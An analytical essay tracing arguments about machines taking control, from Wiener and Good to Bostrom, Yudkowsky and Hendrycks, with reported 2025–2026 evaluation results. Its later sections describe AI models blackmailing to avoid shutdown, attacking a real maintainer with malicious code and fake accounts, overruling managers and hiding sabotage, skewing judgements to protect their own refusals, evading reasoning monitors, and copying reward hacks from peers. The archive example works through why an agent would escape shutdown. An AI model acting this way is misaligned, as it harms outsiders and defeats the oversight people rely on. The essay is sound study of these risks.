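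All this answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce, but only in principle. Von Neumann assumed a supply of ready-made parts, and he admitted that this left out half the problem, perhaps the more important half. In a later version he replaced the parts with an endless grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. This version also leaves out the work of producing materials, such as mining ore and smelting steel. People might also never choose to build a self-reproducing machine to sell, since each customer would need to buy only one.

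### The bottle factory

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), he complained that people had dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it. He thought this assumption had been more reasonable in Butler's time, when machines supplied only power, than in his own, when some of them did a certain amount of thinking.

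Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. A simple checkers program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces or how freely they can move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program stops from time to time to work out which weights would have best separated its past wins from its losses, then plays on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, such programs could clearly outplay their programmers.

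Wiener worried more about machines' speed than about their skill. People may be able to understand anything a machine does, given enough time, but the machine may have finished by then. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but patients cannot feel the position of their limbs, and so cannot stand. People in charge of a fast machine might similarly be able to switch it off but not know when to do so. This is a problem for Turing's suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments, because somebody has to recognise those moments.

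Wiener's second worry was that a machine might follow instructions that did not match what people wanted. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum production may be bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. If generals train a machine on war games whose scoring does not match what the country wants, it may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener drew the same lesson from stories about magic, in which wishes come true too literally. People who start a machine they cannot interrupt, he wrote, should be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This is an early statement of the problem now called alignment, which is how to make an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value.

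This supports the premise that control follows ability much better than anything Butler offered. It explains how people could lose control of a machine they own, even though it has no wish to rule and may not be very clever. But succession also requires machines to gain control of people, and the bottle-maker's factory does not gain control of him when he loses control of it. People can also recover from such a mistake, unless it is as large as a war.

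Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. The comparison is doubtful if it depends on the slave's own wishes, since a machine may not have any, but it works better as a point about orders. A slave who sees that an order will defeat its own purpose is most useful if he does not follow it to the letter. The more an owner relies on this judgement, the more decisions the slave makes, even if he is perfectly loyal.

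### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. A machine is not a genie, he wrote, according to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. It has no will, and unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must believe either in magic or that people are as mechanical as machines.

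Turing had dealt with much of this nine years earlier, in a talk that discussed a remark by Ada Lovelace. She wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do whatever people know how to order it to perform. Turing accepted that a computer does only what people order it to do, but added that they need not know what their orders will lead to. Samuel's own program is an example. He put in the rules for adjusting the weights, but not the weights that resulted. If he had known the best weights in advance, he would have had little need for a program that learned them.

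Samuel's account of machines is also compatible with most of what Wiener feared. Wiener's example of the bottle factory doesn't require the machine to have magic or a will. Its owner instructs it to maximise production, and its plan to keep making bottles that nobody wants is the kind of subsidiary intention Samuel described. The danger comes from the machine doing precisely what it was told. Samuel's account is a stronger objection to the comparison with slavery, and stronger still to Butler's picture of a machine race that ends up supreme. If a machine's aims all derive from its programmer, Wiener needed some further reason to expect it to dominate anyone.

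Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) said that AI was neither a myth nor a threat to man. In 1981 he reviewed one of Wiener's earlier papers in comments titled *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, and judged that Wiener's later fears had proved "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. That was true, but the computers of 1981 mostly stored and processed information under close direction, so their good record was weak evidence about machines that act faster than people can follow. In a draft of the same comments, Samuel (1981) expected computers to move into many kinds of work that Wiener had thought closed to them.

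Samuel also objected there to blaming the computer for "man's failings". He is right that the blame belongs to the bottle-maker, who gave the bad instruction, but the bottle-maker is still bankrupt. The two men's views had once been closer than their quarrel suggests. In the 1952 paper Samuel was reviewing, Wiener had said that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in an independent will, which describes the bottle factory well.

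### Good's intelligence explosion

Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* described how this might begin. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, they could probably build one that matched a human baby, and with slightly more, one that matched the baby Isaac Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

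The best-known version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave people far behind.

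The first step of this argument is sound if people designed the ultraintelligent machine themselves. Since the machine is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, unless their design was already close to the best possible. But this does not show that the second machine can improve on itself by as much, or as quickly. Writers of fiction had already imagined machines that design their successors. Good gave a reason to expect at least one such step, but "unquestionably" is too strong for the steps after it.

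Good considered several objections. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the price. To the objection that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, he answered that it could improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He conceded that there might be a ceiling on machine intelligence, though he thought the odds were against it. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century, but none had been built by either date.

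### When does improvement become an explosion?

Whether there is an explosion depends on how long each redesign takes and how much it achieves. Suppose the first redesign takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of redesigns would then be finished within 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 years. If each takes 90% as long as the one before, the limit is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 years. If every redesign takes 10 years, there is no such limit and no explosion, because every ten redesigns take another century.

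Even if each redesign is quicker than the last, the total time can grow without limit. If the redesigns take 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the first thousand take about 75 years, and there is no date by which all of them are done. The gains in ability can also shrink too quickly to add up to much. If the first redesign adds 10% of the original machine's ability, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, even an infinite number of redesigns would add only 20%.

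In practice, the halving could not go on forever. By the twentieth redesign, the machines would have about ten minutes to design and build their successor, and factories and experiments do not work that fast. But such a limit would not preserve human primacy. If no redesign could take less than a month, the machines would reach that limit after about 20 years and then produce twelve new generations a year.

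A simple equation covers many of these cases:

dI/dt = kI^p

Here I is the machine's ability, t is time, and dI/dt is the rate at which its ability grows. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. When ability doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^p, so it stays the same if p is 0, doubles if p is 1, and quadruples if p is 2.

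If ability starts at 1, the solution is I = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p)) when p is not 1, and I = e^(kt) when p is 1. The table shows the results for k = 0.1 with t in years, so ability initially grows at 10% a year in every case.

| p | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 | Growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last |
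| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | Ability doubles about every 7 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | No value | Ability becomes infinite after 10 years |

When p is below 1, ability keeps growing but the percentage growth rate falls. When p equals 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the equation gives infinite ability at time 1/((p − 1)k). No real machine can be infinitely able, so the equation must fail before then, when the machines reach some limit that it leaves out. If every redesign doubles a machine's ability, then p = 2 means that each redesign takes half as long as the last, and p = 1 means that all redesigns take the same time.

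The early years look much the same in all three rows. After five years, the machine heading for infinity is only 28% ahead of the one whose growth is slowing. Anyone judging the kind of growth from those years could easily get it wrong.

More capable machines do more research, which raises p, but the easy improvements tend to come first, which lowers it. Suppose that machines with twice the ability do twice as much useful research in a year. If further gains are no harder to find than before, p is 1. If each further gain takes twice as much research, the two effects cancel and p is 0. For p to be 2, there would have to be another effect, for example if more capable machines earned enough money to pay for twice as many computers. Good's argument does not determine the value of p, and people could not measure it until machines were doing a fair share of AI research.

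An explosion in Good's sense is possible even when p is 1 or less. In a note to his 1962 essay, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Muehlhauser (2012), defending the idea against a critic, likewise required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. A large k can produce such growth when p is low. With p at 0.5 and k at 10, ability rises 36-fold in the first year. Even slowing growth could therefore leave people far behind if it started fast enough.

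### Docile enough

In his most famous sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention man need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A machine that meets this condition is already under control in the most important way, because it gives honest advice about itself. Otherwise, its advice may be bad but sound just as good. People could check some of it, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but they would be checking the work of a machine far more intelligent than they are.

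Good had written in his 1959 report that it would be important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", and that otherwise the explosion might lead to the extermination of the human race. This aim raises Wiener's problem, because nobody knows how to specify "serving human beings" in full. A machine that pursued only an imitation of it would repeat the bottle factory's failure on a much larger scale. The aim would also have to survive every redesign. If each new generation had a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of the first 50 did so would be only about 61%. A docile machine might improve those odds by building only successors that it was sure would keep the aim, but this would slow the explosion.

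Good still did not want to delay. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which is almost the reverse of Butler's call for war against the machines. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might instead become redundant. But if nobody knows whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, that is a strong reason to find out before building it.

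## Why would more intelligent machines take control from their makers?

Butler's successors to humanity have "a spirit that knows no wants", so they have no motive to rule anyone. Turing did not suggest a motive for machines to take control either. In Wiener's example, an automated bottle factory ruins its owner but does not govern him. More recent writers have tried to explain why machines would take control without assuming that they would be greedy, angry or ambitious.

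### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now, he writes, have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow" (quoted in a Cato Institute review of the book). Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and asks whether humans could keep control of their own future alongside much more intelligent machines.

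Gorillas make a better comparison than Butler's horses and dogs because people didn't breed them or set out to rule them. People cleared forests for timber and farmland, and the gorillas lost their habitat. A more intelligent species can ruin the prospects of a less intelligent one while pursuing its own aims. But the comparison doesn't explain how a machine would come to have aims of its own, since machines, unlike humans, start out as another species' property.

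The argument also seems to imply that clever people should end up ruling less clever ones, which they generally don't. Many academics, for example, are cleverer than the ministers who set their universities' budgets. The usual reply is that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and gorillas. Even the cleverest person has one body and needs sleep, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once.

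The reply is fair about the size of the gap, but individual intelligence is only part of what separates people from gorillas. An unarmed professor alone in a forest has no power over a gorilla. People control the gorillas' future through language, tools and the combined work of millions. A machine would need something similar, such as money, computers, or people willing to do what it asked. Taking control therefore requires skill at planning, persuading and acquiring resources, and a machine could be superb at proving theorems without having much of that skill.

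If "ability" means skill at getting one's way, the premise that control follows ability is much more plausible, though partly by definition, since a machine far better than people at getting its way will usually get it. But the machine's goals might match what people want, so the argument also needs a reason to expect a conflict.

### Any goal with any intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, so that a position on one does not determine the position on the other.

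A chess program shows the idea on a small scale. It searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will be just as good at finding ways to lose.

The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple mind could not represent a complicated goal, and an agent whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers reject the thesis altogether, because they think any sufficiently rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. But a being can recognise a moral truth without acting on it, as when someone commits fraud knowing that it is wrong.

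If Bostrom is right, we can't assume that superior machines would be the moral models Butler described. But his thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build. It allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as well as one devoted to counting grains of sand, so it isn't enough on its own to predict which goals a superintelligence would have.

### A harmless goal and an off switch

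The prediction comes from a second thesis, instrumental convergence. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with all sorts of goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom developed this into the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with almost any goal. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources.

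Suppose an archive runs an AI agent whose only goal is to transcribe as many old letters as possible in the next 100 days. It transcribes 1,000 a day, so if nobody interferes it will finish 100,000. There is a 20% chance that the archivists are about to switch it off because they need the computer. If the agent does nothing, it can expect to transcribe 0.8 × 100,000 = 80,000 letters. If it uses one day to copy itself to a computer the archivists don't know about, it can expect to transcribe 99,000. The agent therefore has a reason to escape, even though it does not fear death or resent the archivists.

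Now suppose the archivists might notice the copying, and would then switch off both copies at once. If the chance that they notice is c, the agent can expect (1 − c) × 99,000 letters from copying itself, which is more than 80,000 only if c is below about 19%. An agent that the archivists would probably catch has good reason to behave, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what a more capable agent with the same goal would do.

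The example depends on the goal being open-ended. An agent told to transcribe 500 letters and stop would finish in half a day and have little reason to hide. The example also depends on the agent being sure of its goal. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat people's decisions as evidence about it. Suppose such an agent thinks its next plan has a 70% chance of doing the archivists 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing them 20 units of harm. Going ahead regardless would do 7 − 6 = 1 unit of good on average. If the archivists can switch the agent off, and do so only when the plan is harmful, the average is 7. The agent then has a reason to leave the switch alone, but it loses that reason once it is certain, rightly or wrongly, that it knows what the archivists want.

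Some sceptics deny that intelligent machines would want power. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. He held that humans have an urge to dominate because they evolved by natural selection, a competitive process, and that machines engineers design need not have that urge. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same argument in *Scientific American* in 2019.

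This is a good objection to Čapek's angry robots, but it doesn't apply to the agent in the archive, which has no urge to dominate and escapes for the sake of the letters. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation is close to Bostrom's first thesis. They disagree mainly about engineers, whom Pinker expects to test their machines and build in safeguards, as they do with other technology. A competent engineer would not knowingly build an agent that cared only about letters, but the danger is greater if engineers cannot reliably give a machine the goal they intend.

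### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, but they do not write in its goals and understand little of what the numbers do. Training rewards good behaviour, which several different inner goals could produce. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants. It produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A superintelligence might likewise come to want something that went along with high scores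 in training but that its makers did not intend.

A machine pursuing almost any strange goal without limit would do better with more energy and materials, including those that people need to live. This tendency of different goals to require the same means is called instrumental convergence. People might also try to switch the machine off or build a rival. It would therefore have reasons to remove them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it would succeed, even if nobody can predict how, just as anyone can predict that the best chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. They add that people could not learn from a failure that killed everyone.

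Each of these steps is plausible, but extinction is nearly certain only if every step is nearly certain. The machine must acquire goals that conflict with human survival, it must act on them, people must fail to stop it, and the result must be extinction rather than a milder loss of control. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 66%. That would be a terrible risk, but it is far from certain that "everyone dies". The chess comparison supports only the claim that people would fail to stop the machine, and it assumes a contest in which both sides already want to win.

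Trained systems may also have no stable long-term goals. The same AI model answers millions of unrelated requests, and its apparent goals change with its instructions. It might never have a goal that lasts long enough to give it a reason to take control. But customers pay for agents that can finish long tasks, so companies train models to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles. Even an agent whose goal lasts only a day has a reason to prevent interference that day. Taking over the world, however, would probably require a machine to pursue the same plan for months, across many copies of itself and despite retraining. The objection is therefore much stronger against predictions of human extinction than against predictions of smaller acts of disobedience, which researchers have already seen.

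### What models have done

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere put AI models in a situation much like the archive example. In one test, the model managed email for a fictional company and could read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to prevent the shutdown, so the test shows what a model may do in such a situation but not how often one would arise. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against this behaviour.

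A less artificial case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' hacking skills by having them retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer rejected the code, according to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

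Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was part of the simulation, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, however, about four statements were enough for it to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside its task. With a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

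The model also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not real. In 90% of its answers on the subject, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that help them finish their tasks.

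The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The table lists each company's models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Company | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
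| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, which is evidence against the idea that more capable models must behave worse. OpenAI's newer models behaved worse than its earlier ones. But GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might act differently in a real network.

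The improvement at Anthropic may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs. The newer models did so much more often, and may have behaved well because they suspected a test. Results also depend on the test. Anthropic studied four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems, and built a simulation based partly on one of them. In that simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

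Models also differed in why they held back. Most of the newer ones usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 did not attack, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. As in the archive, an agent may behave well only because misbehaving would not work. Such a model could become more dangerous as it became more capable, even if its goals stayed the same.

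These incidents are good evidence that models can pursue a goal by means their makers have forbidden, as instrumental convergence predicts, but much weaker evidence for a takeover. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise people had given it, and Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents it studied. Mythos 5 also did not get far. Thubron reports that AISI cut off its most capable models within about an hour of noticing unusual network traffic. A takeover would require a model to keep going after people noticed it and tried to stop it.

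Some experiments have found models acting on aims that nobody gave them. Lynch and colleagues placed 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory, where each had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and been overruled by its managers. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Only one of the other models acted covertly, and it did so once. Most of the others sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so the rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use. Separately, UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

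An AI that overrules its managers for ethical reasons is closer to what a takeover would need than one that hacks strangers, because it replaces its managers' judgement about what should happen with its own. This behaviour may still sound less worrying than hacking.

### Could machines keep one another in check?

Even if one machine had the motive and the ability to take over, others might stop it. States have often allied against a neighbour growing too strong, and machines with different goals could do the same. AI companies already use some models to monitor others. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in its four incidents. But another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat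 the environment as simulated.

A machine may also have its own reasons to protect the one it is checking. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the right answer was "no". When the judges learned that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74% of the time. When a "yes" would have that effect, it answered wrongly only 3% of the time. A stricter definition of following instructions greatly reduced the errors. Models from other companies made far fewer errors even without the stricter definition. But all the refusals came from a Claude model, and the researchers had picked issues that Claude models tend to care about, so other models might be just as biased on different issues.

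Machines might also cooperate against people. In the AISI incident, according to Thubron, Mythos 5 left public messages offering to work with other agents taking the test, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found the instructions and followed them. This shows that separate agents can combine their efforts without being told to, though they were all attempting the same kind of exercise and were hardly conspiring. Agents can also interfere with one another, as when GPT-5.6 Sol broke into an account that another agent had made.

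A balance of power among machines could prevent any one of them from ruling and still leave people with no say. Human states have checked one another's ambitions for centuries, but this has not protected gorillas. Gorillas have benefited more from people who want them to survive. People in the gorillas' position would depend on what the machines wanted, and could lose influence even if no machine were trying to take it.

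## Could humans lose their place without any machine seeking it?

Butler's professor in *Erewhon* wrote of machines that "they serve that they may rule", but his argument relied on competition among their owners rather than on machines having goals of their own.

The best-known modern version is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means only that they will behave in ways that help them spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. The lancet liver fluke, for example, is a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke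 does this without any plan, because flukes that behave this way leave more offspring.

### Three conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble the ones they came from, and some variants must leave more successors than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to things that are not alive. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft based its next browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

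AI systems vary because many companies make them and customers adapt them to different jobs. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods. AI systems can also pass on improvements they acquire during use, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built at work. Systems that customers like leave more successors, because companies run more copies of them and rivals imitate them.

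AI therefore meets all three conditions, but so do car designs and musical genres, which Hendrycks lists himself, so meeting them is not enough to show that AI will rule humans. The conditions imply that traits that help a system spread will become more common, but not which traits those are.

Hendrycks expects autonomy to be one of them. In a story he tells, a company's AI writes successful advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The staff rarely need to correct it, so they stop checking. Then they simply tell it to run the next campaign, and later they give it a bank account and the power to hire people. Each step saves money, and companies that refuse fall behind. He also expects an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one told "don't break the law", because it has more options.

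The prediction about autonomy is the more convincing of the two, because employers will pay for a system that needs less supervision, while a system that breaks the law can get its owner taken to court.

### A 5% advantage

A small advantage can change a market completely if it lasts. Suppose 1% of a market uses a more autonomous AI system and everyone else uses one that waits for human approval. In each round, say three months, the users of the more autonomous system grow by 5% relative to their rivals. If their share is p, their share after the next round is

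1.05p / (1.05p + 1 − p)

The odds of meeting the more autonomous system, p/(1 − p), therefore rise by a factor of 1.05 each round. They start at 1 to 99 and must reach 1 to 1 for the system to hold half the market. This takes ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 rounds, or between 23 and 24 years. With a 30% advantage, it takes about 18 rounds, or four and a half years.

The share grows slowly at first, from 1% to about 1.05% in the first round. After 47 rounds, half the time it takes to reach 50%, it is still only 9%. The share rises because the cautious firms shrink, so nobody in the model has to decide that machines should have more authority, or even change their mind about it.

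The model leaves out a great deal. Cautious firms can switch systems instead of shrinking, which would speed up the change. The advantage may disappear, for example if it comes from reacting faster than rivals and they become just as fast. Customers may prefer a firm with human staff, and governments may require human approval.

Accidents can also slow or stop the spread. Suppose that in each round the more autonomous system ruins 2% of the firms that use it. Its advantage per round falls from a factor of 1.05 to 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, and reaching half the market takes about 161 rounds. If it ruins 5% of them, the factor is just below 1 and the system never spreads. But if the harm falls on other people instead of the firms that use the system, it spreads as fast as it would without accidents, unless the law makes those firms pay for the damage.

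Even a system with the whole market might not be in control, since its users might still be able to take decisions back from it. The model shows only how competition could put any one user who did so at a disadvantage.

### Breeding or natural selection?

People decide which AI systems to build and keep, so AI evolution looks more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this point central to their reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but dogs meet them too, and breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, often killing those that attack people. Hendrycks's conclusion about selfishness depends on blind selection, in which nobody with foresight chooses, but GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

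Hendrycks had partly anticipated this in an appendix, where he argued that people's choices are often "a function of competition" and not of what they would ideally want. If removing selfish traits makes one developer's systems less competitive, another developer can sell systems that still have those traits.

Greyhound breeding shows how both sides can be right. Breeders choose every mating, but race results determine which breeders do well. A breeder can produce slow, affectionate greyhounds, though few racing owners will buy them. Likewise, if customers want AI systems that act without supervision, developers will supply them. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

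The breeding objection weakens Hendrycks's claim about selfishness more than it weakens the professor's claim about servants and masters, because people could hand over one decision after another even to perfectly obedient machines.

Natural selection can also produce cooperation, as when vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. Hendrycks doubts that this would help people. Animals return favours because they may need help again, and he thinks highly capable AI systems would eventually need nothing from us, though they might cooperate very well with one another.

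The argument has continued in 2026. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry answered that today's AI is entirely domesticated. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) notes that he agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, so the two sides mainly disagree about how close it is. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also supports their proposal to ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators cannot easily use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until somebody defines measurable thresholds for it.

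Boudry also argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. That may be true within a single conversation. But if a company trains its next model partly on users' ratings, misleading answers that please users can shape the next model.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies this possibility in a model where AIs design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each design gets. Fitness, here meaning the share of resources people allocate to a system's descendants, need not rise, because a line of AIs might design worse and worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of copies like itself, the population approaches the highest fitness it can reach. If deceiving the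 human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, selection favours both ability and deception.

For example, an honest system might earn 80 points for its work, while a slightly worse one earns 75 for its work and 10 more for making that work look better than it is. The evaluators will choose the second system without wanting a deceptive one. Boudry and Friederich objected that an AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it was already selfish. Harris's result avoids this problem because the system does not need a motive. But his model is simple, and its AIs cannot communicate or adjust their designs in response to what people do.

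### Cheating by imitation

Harris suggests that people could reduce the danger by selecting AIs with objective tests instead of human judgement. But a test selects for whatever passes it, and some tests contain mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used tests of this flawed kind to study whether cheating spreads from one AI agent to another.

The agents solved programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer.

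OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

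Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Nothing in these networks was labelled. The share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%.

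These agents picked up cheating from one another's work. Retraining played no part, since their weights, the numbers set by training, were fixed. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when traits pass sideways between lineages instead of from parent to offspring. That may make the process less Darwinian, but Vaid's experiments show that bad habits can also spread quickly this way.

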